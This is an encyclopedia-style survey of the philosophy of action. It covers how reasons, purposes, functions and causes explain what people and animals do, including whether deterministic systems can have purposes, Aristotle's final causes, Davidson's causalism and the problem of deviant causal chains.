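# Reasons and purposes in explaining action, and whether deterministic systems can have purposes

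## What a question beginning with why can ask for

The philosophy of action studies what it is to do something, rather than have something happen to you, and how to explain what people do. One can explain an action by citing the person's reason for it, its purpose, or the bodily mechanism that produced the movement. Philosophers have argued since antiquity over whether these explanations compete. They also disagree about animals and machines. Some hold that a thing whose every movement follows from physical law cannot have purposes, and others that people speak of its purposes only until they find out how it works.

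### One run, four answers

Late in the evening, a woman comes down the steps of a railway station, looks at the clock and starts running along the platform. Why is she running?

Asked why a woman is running for a train, a physiologist could answer that light from a clock face reached her retinas, activity spread through the visual and motor areas of her brain, and her leg muscles then contracted in the alternating pattern of a stride. The woman herself would more likely say that it is the last train, and she might add that she is running to get home. A doctor might ask the narrower question of why her heart is beating so fast, and the answer is that a faster beat carries more oxygen to her working muscles. All four answers can be true at the same time.

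The physiologist's answer gives causes. A cause, in the ordinary modern sense, is an event or state that helps bring about another. For example, seeing the clock helped set her legs moving.

"It is the last train" gives a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes two uses of the word. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action, whether or not the agent knows of it. The fact that this is the last train gives even a passenger dozing in the waiting room a reason to hurry. A motivating reason is the consideration, good or bad, that someone acted on. If the woman has misread the timetable and another train leaves at midnight, she still ran because, as she thought, this was the last one.

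A purpose is what something is done for, such as getting home, and it answers the question "in order to do what?". "Goal" is used more widely here, for the outcome towards which behaviour is directed, whether or not anyone has that outcome in mind. In *Teleology*, a book on the metaphysics of ends, Tugby counts his readers as goal-directed systems and thinks that his house plants and thermostats arguably are too. He warns, though, that biologists who call systems goal-directed do not mean that every such system is a purposeful agent.

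The function of a part or trait is what it is for within the system that contains it. The woman did not speed up her heart in order to do anything, and she could be unaware of what the faster beat achieves, but it still has a function. A heart also makes a thumping noise, which is not its function, and it malfunctions when it fails to do what it is for. Philosophers disagree about what grounds these distinctions. Tugby favours the view that a part performs a function when it contributes to a goal of the system; on rival accounts, its function depends on the history of natural selection that put it there. Functions can also be hard to spot. Tugby remembers a photograph of a donkey that seemed to be laughing, with its upper lip curled back. He says he had always thought the pose was an accident, but the movement exposes an organ that the donkey uses to sense pheromones in the air.

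"To get home" and "to carry more oxygen" are both teleological explanations (from the Greek *telos*, "end"), because they explain an action or a thing by what it is for. A mechanistic explanation uses parts, their states and the causal laws they obey. The woman's reason doesn't fit neatly under either label, and whether it explains her running by causing it is a separate, long-standing dispute.

Teleological explanations typically explain something happening now by an outcome it tends to bring about, so some critics suspect that they require future causes. But the outcome need never occur. The woman was running to get home even if the doors closed before she reached them, and, as Tugby points out, a knife that never leaves its drawer is still for cutting.

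### Determinism, and what it does not imply

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, determinism is true if, given the way things are at a time *t*, natural law fixes the way things go from then on. More exactly, the world is deterministic if a complete description of it at *t*, together with the laws of nature, logically entails a complete description of it at every later time.

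The definition leaves out the word "cause" on purpose. An ordinary cause guarantees its effect only if nothing interferes, and nobody could list everything that might. In the encyclopedia's example, the start of a televised football game will send a man to the fridge for a beer, unless his phone is about to ring with tragic news or an asteroid is about to hit the house. The description has to cover the whole world for much the same reason. A perfect description of the railway station at twenty to twelve does not determine what the woman will do five minutes later, since a call from her sister across town may reach her in between.

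People also call a single system deterministic if it will do the same thing again when shielded from outside influence and returned to exactly the same starting state. A computer that starts up the same way every morning comes close. The question about machines usually concerns determinism in this sense.

Three other ideas are often associated with determinism, but none of them implies it. One is mechanism. Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Resolving teleology's false dilemma*, adopt what they call the consensus view, on which a mechanism is a set of entities and activities whose organisation is responsible for some phenomenon. This definition doesn't require the activities to run the same way every time. In a Geiger counter, for example, a particle ionises the gas in a tube, the gas conducts for an instant, and a loudspeaker clicks. But on the usual reading of quantum mechanics, no earlier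 state of the world fixes when the next atom in the sample will decay, so the mechanism is stochastic, meaning that its operation involves chance.

Materialism is the view that everything that exists is physical or rests on what is physical. Babcock and McShea observe that people mistakenly infer "everything is determined" from "everything is physical", and they trace the mistake back to the ancient Epicureans. Neither view implies the other, since a purely material world could have laws that give only probabilities, and a world with immaterial souls could be deterministic if the souls obeyed strict laws. Babcock and McShea accept materialism and assume determinism for the sake of argument. Without contradiction, they also reject the claim that all science reduces to physics and have serious doubts about treating organisms as machines.

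Determinism has also been confused with predictability, but a future can be fixed without anyone being able to predict it. The French mathematician Laplace linked the two in 1820, when he expressed determinism by imagining an intelligence that knew every force and position in nature at one instant, and for which nothing in the future would be uncertain. The encyclopedia shows how they differ with the example of a frictionless billiard table that has a rounded obstacle in the middle and a ball that obeys Newton's laws. Two shots that start in almost the same direction stay close together while they bounce off the straight cushions. Each collision with the obstacle widens the gap between them, and after several collisions their paths are completely different. Any error in measuring the first shot, however small, soon makes the forecast wrong.

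Such a table can even look like a random device. If someone noted every thirty seconds which quarter of the table held the ball, the sequence would look highly random. If they noted its position ten times a second on a grid of two-centimetre squares, the sequence would be far from random. How random a system looks therefore depends partly on how closely one observes it. Prediction is also possible without determinism. Nobody can say when a given radioactive atom will decay, but it is easy to calculate what share of a large sample will decay within an hour.

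Determinism also differs from fate. If the woman were fated to get home, she would get there whatever she did. In a deterministic world, she may well get home because she ran, and she might not have got home that night if she had walked.

We do not know whether our world is deterministic. Many physicists have taken quantum mechanics to show that it is not, but David Bohm's version of the theory gives particles definite, determined paths. Even Newton's mechanics, the usual model of a deterministic theory, seems to allow exceptions. The philosopher John Norton described a specially shaped dome on which a ball at rest at the top may start to slide at any moment, in any direction, without breaking Newton's laws, though other philosophers doubt that the dome counts as a proper Newtonian system. Whether the world is deterministic matters little to the question about purposes. If a particle popped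 into existence without cause once in a thousand years, determinism would be strictly false, but anyone who thought determinism threatened human action would have just as much reason to worry.

### How purposes became suspect

The complaint that a mechanical explanation can leave out the point of an action goes back at least to Plato's *Phaedo*. Socrates, awaiting execution, recalls his disappointment with the philosopher Anaxagoras, who had promised to explain the world by mind and then wrote about air and ether. He compares this to explaining why he sits in prison by describing his bones and the muscles that bend his limbs. The same bones and muscles would have carried him to Megara or Boeotia long ago, he says, if he had not thought it better to stay and accept the sentence. He grants that he could not carry out his purposes without them, but calls them a condition of what he does, not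 its cause. The objection is hard to answer if the explanation covers only bones and muscles. It is weaker against a physiology that includes the brain, since his brain would presumably have been in a different state had he fled.

In *Physics*, Aristotle allowed both sorts of answer. He took the search for causes to be the search for answers to "why?", and he found four kinds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Causality* describes them as what a thing is made of (the material cause), what it is (the formal cause), where the change came from (the efficient cause), and what the thing or the change is for (the final cause). Bronze is the material cause of a statue, and the finished statue is the final cause of every step in the casting. Aristotle's word for "cause" is therefore much broader than the modern one and is sometimes closer to "explanation". The question "Why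 is a man walking about?" can be answered with an end, "to be healthy". "Why did they go to war?" can be answered with the origin of the change, "because there had been a raid", or with its end, "so that they might rule".

A final cause in this sense can exist without any mind thinking of it. Aristotle thought it absurd to deny purpose in nature just because nobody can observe nature deliberating. Swallows build nests and spiders spin webs without inquiry or deliberation, and he believed that plants send down roots for the sake of nourishment.

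Aristotle also raised a strong objection to his own view. Rain falls because vapour rises, cools and comes down as water, not in order to make the corn grow, though the corn happens to benefit. In the same way, front teeth might come up sharp and back teeth broad by material necessity. Animals whose parts happened to suit them might then have survived while the rest died out, as Empedocles had said of his ox-bodied creatures with human faces. Aristotle replied that coincidences are rare, whereas teeth come up this way always or nearly always, and he argued that anything so regular must happen for a purpose. The encyclopedia treats this argument as an inference to the best explanation rather than a proof. It was a fair reply to Empedocles, who left the regularity unexplained. It is much weaker against Darwin, because selection combined with inheritance explains why each generation grows the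 same useful teeth without relying on coincidence.

Aristotle's other opponents were atomists such as Democritus, who held that the world consists only of matter and void. Nobody had yet stated determinism as a doctrine, but Babcock and McShea find it implicit in the atomists' view that one material event leads to the next by blind necessity. Epicurus, a later atomist, saw that this threatened free will and made room for it by proposing that atoms occasionally swerve from their paths. By then two camps had formed, one associated with purpose and freedom and the other with matter and necessity, and Babcock and McShea think this division persists in the sciences.

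Seventeenth-century physics gave the materialist camp its great successes. It explained a stone's fall and a planet's orbit by laws of motion, without reference to any goal of the stone or the planet. Descartes wanted final causes kept out of physics, and Spinoza called them human fictions. But according to recent historical work that Tugby reports, the period's thinkers did not abandon teleology, or explanation by ends, as fully as undergraduates commonly hear. Biologists certainly continued to ask what things are for. In the 1960s they asked this about the thymus, a gland in the chest, and the answers led to important discoveries in immunology. On Tugby's reading, philosophers who say that modern science does without teleology usually mean that one could in principle translate all such talk into purely mechanistic terms.

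Two separate challenges to purpose come out of this history. The challenge from determinism starts from the idea that aiming at something involves the possibility of missing it. A lion tries to catch a gazelle and often fails, but if the past and the laws of nature had already settled how every chase would end, it can seem that the lion could not have been trying. The challenge from ignorance is that we say what a thing is for only where we cannot say how it works, so a complete account of the mechanism would leave nothing for the purpose to explain. Only the second challenge applies to a machine with a random component whose workings its engineers fully understand, and only the first would apply to an animal that obeyed deterministic laws nobody had yet discovered.

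## How a reason for acting differs from a purpose

If reasons for acting were just purposes, every argument against purposes would also be an argument against reasons. Ordinary English makes the two easy to confuse. In *Beyond ‘Rationalism’*, Bridges (2023) imagines asking a friend why she drove into the city centre that afternoon. She replies, "My reason was to get a haircut." Her wording is natural, but she has given a purpose.

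Philosophers mostly use "reason" more narrowly. The 2024 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on reasons for action does not count a goal or an intention as a motivating reason, because it is not a consideration in the light of which someone acts. This is partly stipulation, according to the entry, and a few philosophers resist it. Still, the narrower usage marks a real difference, because people with the same purpose can have different reasons. Butterfill (2001), in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, describes a man called Ashwin who buys Sarah lilies to cheer her up. His reason might be that she adores lilies, or that she appreciates it when anyone brings her flowers. In the second case, learning that she can't stand lilies need not stop him.

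### Reasons that favour, motivate or explain

Normative and motivating reasons can differ from each other, and both can differ from a third kind, the merely explanatory reason. The standard example is Shakespeare's Othello, who kills his wife Desdemona because Iago has convinced him that she is unfaithful. She is innocent, and infidelity would hardly have favoured murder anyway, so there is no normative reason for what he does. His motivating reason is her supposed infidelity, but many philosophers doubt that something that never happened can explain anything. The fact that he believes she was unfaithful does explain the killing, and so does his jealousy. These are merely explanatory reasons, because he doesn't take either to count in favour of killing her.

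The last two kinds differ even when nobody has made a mistake. In an example from an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, John finds out that Peter has betrayed him and punches him. John's motivating reason is that Peter betrayed him, which is a fact about Peter. John's knowledge of the betrayal is a fact about John, and it explains why he punches Peter when he does.

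There may also be normative reasons that nobody could act on. Nate loves successful surprise parties and hates spoiled ones, and his friends are waiting in the dark in his living room. The party looks like an excellent reason for him to go home. Yet he can't go home for that reason, because once he knows about the party, it is no longer a surprise. Some philosophers conclude that the party is not a reason for Nate to go home, only a reason for his friends to send him there.

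For much of the twentieth century, most philosophers took motivating reasons to be mental states. Donald Davidson's influential 1963 version paired a desire with a belief about how to satisfy it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the mental-state view is now a minority view, partly because of an argument by Jonathan Dancy. Dancy says it must be possible to act for a good reason, so what motivates us must at least sometimes be what favours the action. For example, the rain favours taking an umbrella. If my belief that it is raining were what motivated me, I would never be acting on what favours the action. A defender can reply that the belief only needs the right content, namely that it is raining. But the content of a belief is not itself a mental state, so a defender who says this comes close to giving up the mental-state view.

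People occasionally act on facts about their own minds. A man who sees his doctor because he is convinced that the security services are following him may be treating his conviction as a symptom. If he went to the police instead, his reason would be that the security services are following him.

### "Because" and "in order to"

Trying to rewrite a "because" answer with "in order to" helps to separate reasons from purposes in ordinary speech. The idea comes from Alfred Schutz, who, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alfred Schutz*, worked out philosophical foundations for Max Weber's sociology. Roth (2022), in *The Phenomenology of the Social World by Alfred Schutz*, explains Schutz's distinction with the example of someone who opens an umbrella as it starts to rain. Her in-order-to motive is the future state she has in view, staying dry. Her because-motive lies in the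 past and led to the action. She saw the rain and knew what rain does to clothes.

Schutz noticed that the word "because" often introduces an in-order-to motive. "Because I want to stay dry" means much the same as "in order to stay dry", so it states a purpose. "Because it is raining" can't be reworded this way unless we assume that the speaker would rather not get wet, which isn't always true. Bridges describes an eight-year-old who comes in from the garden and, when a parent asks why, answers "It's raining." The parent assumes that he wants to keep dry, but he has come in to fetch his boots so that he can stamp in the puddles.

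An answer that fails the test does not state a purpose, but it needn't state a motivating reason either. Schutz's because-motives include influences that the agent never considered. A bank robber's childhood may help explain why he took up robbing banks, although he gave it no thought while planning the job. His childhood is only an explanatory reason. The rain is also a motivating reason, because the woman took it to count in favour of opening her umbrella.

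The test is also less clear when the reason concerns the future. Suppose a finance minister introduces a tax on sugary drinks because it will reduce childhood obesity. Her reason is a prediction about the tax's effects, even though it seems to translate directly into "in order to reduce childhood obesity". Reducing obesity is her purpose only if she is trying to do it. A corrupt minister could accept the same prediction and introduce the same tax in order to help her husband's low-sugar drinks company.

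### Actions that aim at nothing further

Revenge and gratitude pose a more serious problem for the test. In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe called these backward-looking motives, because the ground of the action is something that has already happened. Suppose a man kills the person who killed his brother. We can say that he did it "in order to take revenge", so the answer passes the test grammatically. But Anscombe pointed out that the killing is itself the revenge, not a means of getting some further thing. If he had killed the man in order to inherit a house, the inheritance would have been a further result that came after the killing.

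For Anscombe, the brother's death is the man's motive in this sense, and not just a past event that triggered his action, only if he sees the death as a harm and sees what he does in return as a harm too. If he learned that his brother had died in an accident, he would no longer have anything to avenge. Gratitude works the same way, with benefits in place of harms. The avenger might also have a purpose, such as frightening off his other enemies, but the action makes sense without one.

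Rosalind Hursthouse went further in *Arational Actions* (1991). She collected examples of things people do intentionally in the grip of an emotion, such as jumping for joy, kicking a door in a rage or ruffling the hair of someone they love. In one example, a woman gouges out the eyes in a photograph of someone she hates. She doesn't mistake the photograph for the person or think that this will hurt anyone. Hursthouse argued that such actions have no further end, and that the agent need not see anything good in them. On her view, the woman's hatred may be the full explanation of what she did.

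The woman did not gouge the photograph in order to relieve her feelings, and she might have carried on even if every scratch made her angrier. By contrast, someone who has read that hitting a pillow calms the nerves may hit one for that purpose, and will probably stop if it doesn't work. Other philosophers reply that, in the heat of the moment, gouging the photograph at least looked good to her. This may be true of many outbursts, but it describes how the action struck her, not a further end she had in doing it. Whether she acted for a reason is still in dispute.

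### How a reason bears on a purpose

The examples so far show that reasons and purposes differ, but not how they are connected. In *Reasons and Purposes* (2003), G. F. Schueler proposed that a purpose explains an action, and that the agent's reasons explain why she has that purpose. On his account, deliberation connects the two, because it is where she weighs the considerations for and against acting.

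A purpose is what someone acts in order to achieve, while a reason is a fact that counts for or against acting. Suppose a woman spends her lunch break ringing estate agents in a seaside town in order to find a house near her father. She wants to live near him because he has fallen twice this winter. When she was deciding, she weighed his falls against the fact that her daughter is happy at school and the longer drive to work that the move would mean. She can weigh each of these facts, but she can't weigh the purpose of living near her father until someone says what counts for or against it.

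This is why saying that she wants to move does little to explain her phone calls. She has reasons for wanting to move, and those are also her reasons for picking up the phone. The earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists Schueler among several philosophers who hold that people's desires often rest on considerations about the value of what they desire. Even Othello's desire to kill rests on his belief about what Desdemona has done.

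The reasons need not be good ones. Perhaps the woman's father has kind neighbours and dreads her arrival. Her brother, who thinks the move is a terrible idea, can still explain it by citing the falls, and a friend who thinks she is right would give the same explanation. Both have to grasp what she took to count in favour of moving, but they don't have to agree with her. Schueler also denied that such explanations work by citing causes, which is a separate question.

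Deliberation does not have to identify one option as the best. Bridges, developing an idea of the philosopher Joseph Raz, gives the example of wanting to thank a neighbour for his kindness. He thought of baking a cake, saw that it would express his thanks without interfering with anything else he cared about, and baked it. A bottle of wine would have served just as well. His reason explains why he baked the cake, but not why he baked a cake instead of buying wine, which may have no explanation.

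Reasons for belief differ from reasons for action in how they bear on alternatives. Evidence that it rained last night is also evidence that it didn't stay dry, but a reason to bake a cake is not a reason against buying wine, even if there is only time to do one of them. So a deterministic account of the neighbour's cake might explain why the baker made it instead of buying wine, which his reasons leave open, without showing that he was wrong about those reasons.

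### Being reasonable and seeing that one is

We perform most actions with little or no deliberation. Butterfill asks us to imagine realising that the last bus is about to leave, breaking into a run, and missing it by a wide margin. We may have run because we thought we could reach the bus in time, or because the driver might see us and wait. But perhaps all we felt was dismay, in which case nothing in our thoughts determines which of these was our reason. Our purpose was still clearly to catch the bus.

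Butterfill concludes that there are two kinds of purposive action. Some actions, which he calls "information-based but unreflective", happen because they are in fact reasonable ways of fulfilling the agent's purpose. Others happen partly because the agent takes them to be reasonable, and only these are done for reasons in his sense. When she acts for reasons, the agent feels that what she is doing makes sense and could explain it if she had to, but she doesn't have to recite the reasons to herself. In this report's terms, an unreflective action responds to a normative reason that need not be a motivating reason for the agent.

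Butterfill's argument starts from a dispute about what makes something a person's reason for acting. Suppose Ashwin's reason for buying lilies is that Sarah likes them. The group Butterfill calls Mentalists say this is his reason because he acts on the belief that she likes them. The Teleologists say it is his reason because of the function of his action. On a simplified version of Ruth Millikan's theory, buying flowers has cheered people up in the past because they liked the flowers, and Ashwin buys flowers now because of those successes. His action therefore works in the normal way only if Sarah likes lilies, and this is what makes her liking them his reason. The two groups can agree about all of Ashwin's reasons and still disagree about what makes them his. Butterfill thinks that each group is right about one kind of action.

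To explain acting for a reason, the Mentalists need more than a belief that causes the action. Butterfill imagines a manager, Richard, who wants a subordinate to think well of him and believes that she is very rich. Thinking of her wealth moves him to favour her, although he is convinced that rich people look down on favouritism. He acts on his belief about her wealth, but her wealth is not his reason, because he doesn't see it as counting in favour of what he does. Othello does see Desdemona's supposed infidelity as counting in favour of killing her.

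Butterfill claims that an action can be purposive without any awareness of reasons. He relies on experiments by the psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, which he describes in simplified form. A rat learns that pressing a lever delivers sugar solution, which it likes. The experimenters then make the rat ill, which gives it an aversion to the solution, and withhold the solution while it recovers. When the rat gets the lever back, it presses as vigorously as a rat that still likes sugar. Once some solution arrives, it avoids the bowl and soon stops pressing.

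Butterfill argues that if a simple association between the lever and the outcome controlled the pressing, the aversion should have reduced the pressing from the start. He proposes that the rat still wanted the sugar solution and did not yet know about its aversion. On this reading, the rat pressed the lever to get the solution. Rats probably cannot think about their reasons as reasons, so the action would be purposive but unreflective.

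The pressing alone does not prove this. A rat that pressed out of habit, without regard to what the lever delivered, would also have kept pressing after its illness. The better evidence is that the rat changed its behaviour so soon after encountering the solution again. Butterfill allows that someone may yet explain the behaviour by association, and he says that the real experiments used controls he leaves out. The experiments did not test whether rats can consider reasons. Butterfill assumes they cannot, though few people would dispute this.

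Butterfill supports the other half of his claim, that awareness of reasons changes what people do, with an invented example rather than an experiment. Tom, a driver, wants to impress his passenger, Ayesha, and overtakes recklessly although he knows that bad driving won't impress her. He is acting for a purpose, but irrationally, because the action goes against considerations that he himself accepts. Butterfill argues that a theory based only on the function of the action cannot describe Tom properly. A Teleologist might answer that showing off has often worked in the past and fails here. That would explain why Tom doesn't impress Ayesha, but not how he differs from a driver who wrongly believes that she loves speed, because that difference lies in what Tom knows.

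### Four cases

The table compares four things a person or an animal might do. The middle column lists only considerations that the agent could have seen as favouring the action.

| What happens | Because … | In order to … |
|---|---|---|
| A woman opens an umbrella | it is raining | stay dry |
| A former pupil lays flowers on a teacher's grave | he taught her to read | (nothing further) |
| A rat presses a lever | (nothing that it could weigh) | get sugar solution |
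| A man sneezes | (nothing) | (nothing) |

The former pupil has a reason for laying the flowers, and she could weigh it against the long journey to the cemetery. She does not expect the flowers to bring anything about. As with revenge, the act is not a means to a further result. Laying the flowers is how she thanks him, even though we can say that she lays them "in order to thank him".

People can be in the rat's position too. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined someone with a brute disposition to turn on radios. Suppose this man sees nothing good about turning one on, and does not want to hear the news or fill the silence. When he crosses the room and reaches for the switch, it seems right to say that he does so in order to turn on the radio, but he cannot say what the point of turning it on is. Unlike the rat, he could consider reasons if he had any.

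A man's sneeze has an explanation, perhaps that there was pollen in the air, and it has a function, which is to clear the nose. But he did not treat the pollen as a reason to sneeze, and he did not sneeze to achieve anything. A man who fakes a sneeze to warn a friend that the boss is coming has both a reason and a purpose. If Hursthouse is right, her door-kicker has no reason and no further purpose, like the man who really sneezes, yet he kicks the door intentionally. The lack of a reason and a further purpose therefore does not show that something merely happened to a person.

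### Whether every reason contains a purpose

Bridges would object to the second line of the table. He argues that acting for a reason always means acting for the sake of some end. Anyone who acts for a reason must think the action is suited to something, so there will always be a judgement of the form "by doing this, I will …", where the ending adds something to the description of the action. Examples are "by lending her the money, I will help her through a difficult time" and "by kicking the garden gnome, I will knock it over".

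On this view, the rain is only part of anyone's reason for coming indoors. "It's raining" explains why the eight-year-old came in only if we already know what he wanted. Bridges says that the parent who thinks the child wants to stay dry is right that he is responding to the rain but wrong about his reason.

Bridges considers a person who resigns on principle, because she got her post unfairly and staying would be dishonest, although she realises that the consequences will all be bad. This is the obvious kind of counterexample to his claim, but he takes it as support. Her end is to act with integrity, and she achieves that in the act of resigning rather than through any later result.

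One can accept all this and still distinguish reasons from purposes. If acting with integrity counts as an end, then so does taking revenge, and the former pupil at the grave has the end of thanking her teacher. Bridges has then shown that every action done for a reason has an end in a broad sense, but not that every such action aims at something further, which Anscombe denied of revenge. Hursthouse's examples don't count against him, since she agrees that people who gouge photographs in a rage are not acting for a reason.

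A reason and an end also play different roles in explaining an action, even when they always come together. The woman who resigns presumably cared about integrity long before she took the post. Resigning is a way of acting with integrity because she got the post unfairly. Likewise, coming indoors is a way of staying dry because it is raining. Reasons can also bear on the end itself, as the father's falls did on his daughter's plan to live near him. Bridges agrees that we can often ask what reason someone has to pursue an end, and that the answer may be "none". If there is a reason, it may point to a further end, but he follows Aristotle in holding that the questions must eventually stop at something worth pursuing in itself.

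If Bridges is right, anyone who acts for a reason also acts for an end. The reverse does not follow, because a rat may press a lever to get sugar solution without being able to ask whether it should.

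## Whether reasons and purposes explain actions as causes

In "The window broke because a stone hit it", the word "because" introduces a cause. Philosophers disagree about whether it means the same thing in "She ran because it was the last train". In the early 1960s, many were sure that it did not. *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a history of the dispute, describes a consensus that even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" did not cite the decision as a cause of the kneeling. The 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" did the most to break that consensus. Since then, the dominant view in the philosophy of action has been causalism, which holds that reasons explain actions by causing them.

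### An attitude, a belief and a cause

Davidson's theory, set out in a 1963 paper reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), has two parts. First, anyone who acts for a reason has an attitude in favour of actions of a certain kind, which Davidson called a "pro attitude", and believes that her action is of that kind. He called the attitude and belief together a "primary reason". Second, the primary reason causes the action.

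Pro attitudes include desires, moral principles, tastes, economic prejudices and sudden urges. They need not involve thinking that the action is worth doing. Davidson says a man might have a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint without ever thinking it a good idea, even at the moment he gives in. We seldom mention both the pro attitude and the belief that make up a primary reason. Someone who says she is pulling up weeds because she wants a beautiful lawn doesn't need to add that she believes weeding will help.

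A primary reason explains an action only under certain descriptions. Suppose a man flips a switch, turns on the light and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler outside. Davidson holds that these are three descriptions of one action. The man's wish for light explains why he flipped the switch, but not why he alerted the prowler.

Some philosophers objected that attitudes and beliefs can't be causes, because they are states and causes are events. Davidson answered that we often name states as causes, as when we say a bridge collapsed because of a structural defect. There is usually an event as well. For example, a driver who raises his arm to signal a turn has just noticed the turn coming up. A. I. Melden, one of the leading anti-causalists, challenged causalists to name a mental event that occurs whenever anyone intentionally raises an arm. Nobody can, but bridge collapses have causes even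 though nobody can name a single kind of event that precedes them all.

One can accept the causal part of the theory without the rest. Someone who thinks that the rain itself, not a belief about it, is a woman's reason for opening her umbrella can still say that seeing the rain caused her to open it. Stout (1991) defended a position of this sort in *The Teleological Explanation of Action*. If Boris returned a jacket because he couldn't afford it, Stout thought the basic explanation was the fact about his finances, not his belief about them. He still thought the explanation was causal. In his view, an action results from a process that adapts what it produces to whatever is rational in the circumstances.

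### Two reasons and one action

The main argument for causalism concerns people who have more than one reason for an action. Löhrer (2016), in *Actions, Reason Explanations, and Values*, takes an example from Alfred Mele, a prominent causalist. Al wants to mow his lawn this week, and this morning suits his schedule. He also wants to get back at his neighbour, who recently woke him by starting her mower at dawn. Al mows his lawn this morning for only one of these reasons. Either reason would make sense of his action, so what makes it true that he acted on one and not the other?

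The argument runs as follows:

1. A person can have a reason to do something, and do it, without doing it for that reason.
2. So acting for a reason takes more than having an attitude and a belief that make the action reasonable, and then performing it.
3. The missing element is whatever "because" means in "she did it because she had that reason".
4. If the reason caused the action, we would understand this "because", since we already understand causes elsewhere. Nobody has offered a satisfactory alternative.
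5. So the reasons for which people act cause their actions.

Al's case makes the first step hard to deny, and the next two add little to it. The argument depends mostly on the fourth. Speaks (2004), in the lecture notes *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, describes the main argument as the claim that there is no real alternative.

Davidson considered one alternative, from philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein, who said that a reason explains an action by placing it in a wider pattern of rules and practices. For example, we understand why a driver raises his arm once we see that he is coming to a turn and knows he ought to signal. But the driver could know all this and raise his arm to greet a friend on the pavement. He would then have a reason to signal, but it would not be his reason for raising his arm. The pattern explains the action only if we add that he raised his arm because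 of the turn, and that "because" is what the account was supposed to explain.

The strength of such an argument depends on how weak the rival accounts are. Löhrer also objects that causalism guarantees only that some physical cause corresponds to the reason for which Al acted, without identifying which of his reasons that was. A causalist can reply that the theory is meant to explain what it is for Al to have mowed out of revenge, and that it can do this without giving his neighbour a way to find out whether he did.

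### Whether a reason is too close to an action to cause it

Before 1963, many philosophers thought they could rule out causalism on logical grounds. David Hume had argued that a cause and its effect are distinct, and that only experience can teach us which causes go with which effects. But we can't say what a desire to turn on the light is without mentioning turning on the light. Melden and others concluded that the desire and the action are logically connected, so the desire cannot cause the action.

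Davidson replied that logical connections hold between descriptions of events, while causation holds between the events themselves, however we describe them. If a spark caused an explosion, we can call the spark "the cause of the explosion". The sentence "the cause of the explosion caused the explosion" is then trivially true, but the spark still caused the explosion.

He also denied that wanting and doing are as tightly connected as the objection requires. If calling a substance soluble just means that it dissolves when placed in water, citing its solubility does little to explain why it dissolved. But wanting to do something is more than being disposed to do it. A passenger who badly wants to get home may sit on the platform because she thinks the last train has gone, and her desire shows in her misery instead.

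Another version of the objection appealed to laws. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that ordinary causal claims imply generalisations, whereas saying that a man did something because he was threatened doesn't imply that he would do the same again in the same circumstances. Davidson agreed that no strict laws connect reasons with actions, but he pointed out that someone who sees a rock smash a window knows what broke it without knowing any law that predicts which blows will break which windows. He held that a causal claim implies only that some law covers the two events under some description. If a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's newspaper caused a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's, we shouldn't expect a law relating events reported on those pages. The laws that cover actions might likewise be about neurology, chemistry or physics rather than reasons.

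This meets the objection but creates a difficulty, which Moya (1998) describes in *Reason and Causation in Davidson's Theory of Action Explanation*. The woman's running is reasonable because she wanted to get home. But if the relevant law concerns only her brain chemistry, the fact that her desire was to get home may make no difference to what her legs do. Whether complete physical causes leave any room for purposes is a separate question.

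### Causes that work in the wrong way

Davidson himself raised the best-known problem for causalism in a 1973 paper. He imagined a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens and the other man falls. His desire and belief together caused him to loosen his grip, yet he didn't let go intentionally, and he may never have chosen to. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

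A causal chain can also be deviant outside the agent's body. In an example that the paper credits to Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at someone and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. David Armstrong proposed that an effect is intentional only if it comes about roughly as the agent's practical reasoning had laid out. The gunman planned to kill with a bullet, so on this view he did not kill his victim intentionally, though he did pull the trigger intentionally. Davidson was not sure that this solved the problem. It doesn't solve the climber case, because that chain goes wrong before the climber has done anything. Requiring the attitude and belief to first cause a desire to loosen his hold doesn't help either, since that desire could also unnerve him.

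To block the nervous route, Mele imagined agents with a device in their brains that lets a command reach the muscles only if it comes directly from an intention, not from a state of nerves. With such a device, the climber's hands would have stayed closed. Löhrer objects that nerves are not always an obstacle to action. Some competitors reach their best performance only because the intention to do so makes them nervous, and they still perform intentionally. This shows that nervousness can play a part in producing an intentional action, but not that an action can still be intentional when nervousness takes over from the intention completely, as it does with the climber.

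In *The Deviance in Deviant Causal Chains*, McDonnell looks for the problem in the causal relation itself, using Stephen Yablo's principle that a cause should be proportional to its effect. For example, if a pigeon pecks at anything red, a card makes it peck by being red, not by being scarlet. Applied to the climber, the principle suggests that his grip loosened because he was unnerved, since any equally alarming thought would have had the same effect.

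According to Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, most causalists now hold that an intention must guide and sustain the movement as it unfolds, not just start it. A climber who was letting go of the rope intentionally would have shaken it free if it had caught on his glove. The unnerved climber's intention, if he had one, did nothing to keep the movement on course. This seems to describe the difference well, but guiding a movement towards an outcome sounds like goal-directed behaviour, which causalists set out to explain by causes. To complete their account, they need to describe guidance itself in purely causal terms.

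Others have drawn more radical conclusions. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, recommends giving up causal theories and starting from guidance, an idea he takes from Harry Frankfurt. In one of Frankfurt's examples, a driver coasting downhill is content with the car's speed and direction and does nothing to change them, but she still guides the car because she is ready to intervene. Moya keeps causation but treats it as part of what it is for a reason to justify an action. He compares acting with drawing a conclusion. Someone who believes certain premises may come to believe what follows from them after a blow to the head, but her new belief is justified only if she holds it because she sees that it follows. Similarly, the climber's reasons could have justified letting go, but they did not justify what happened.

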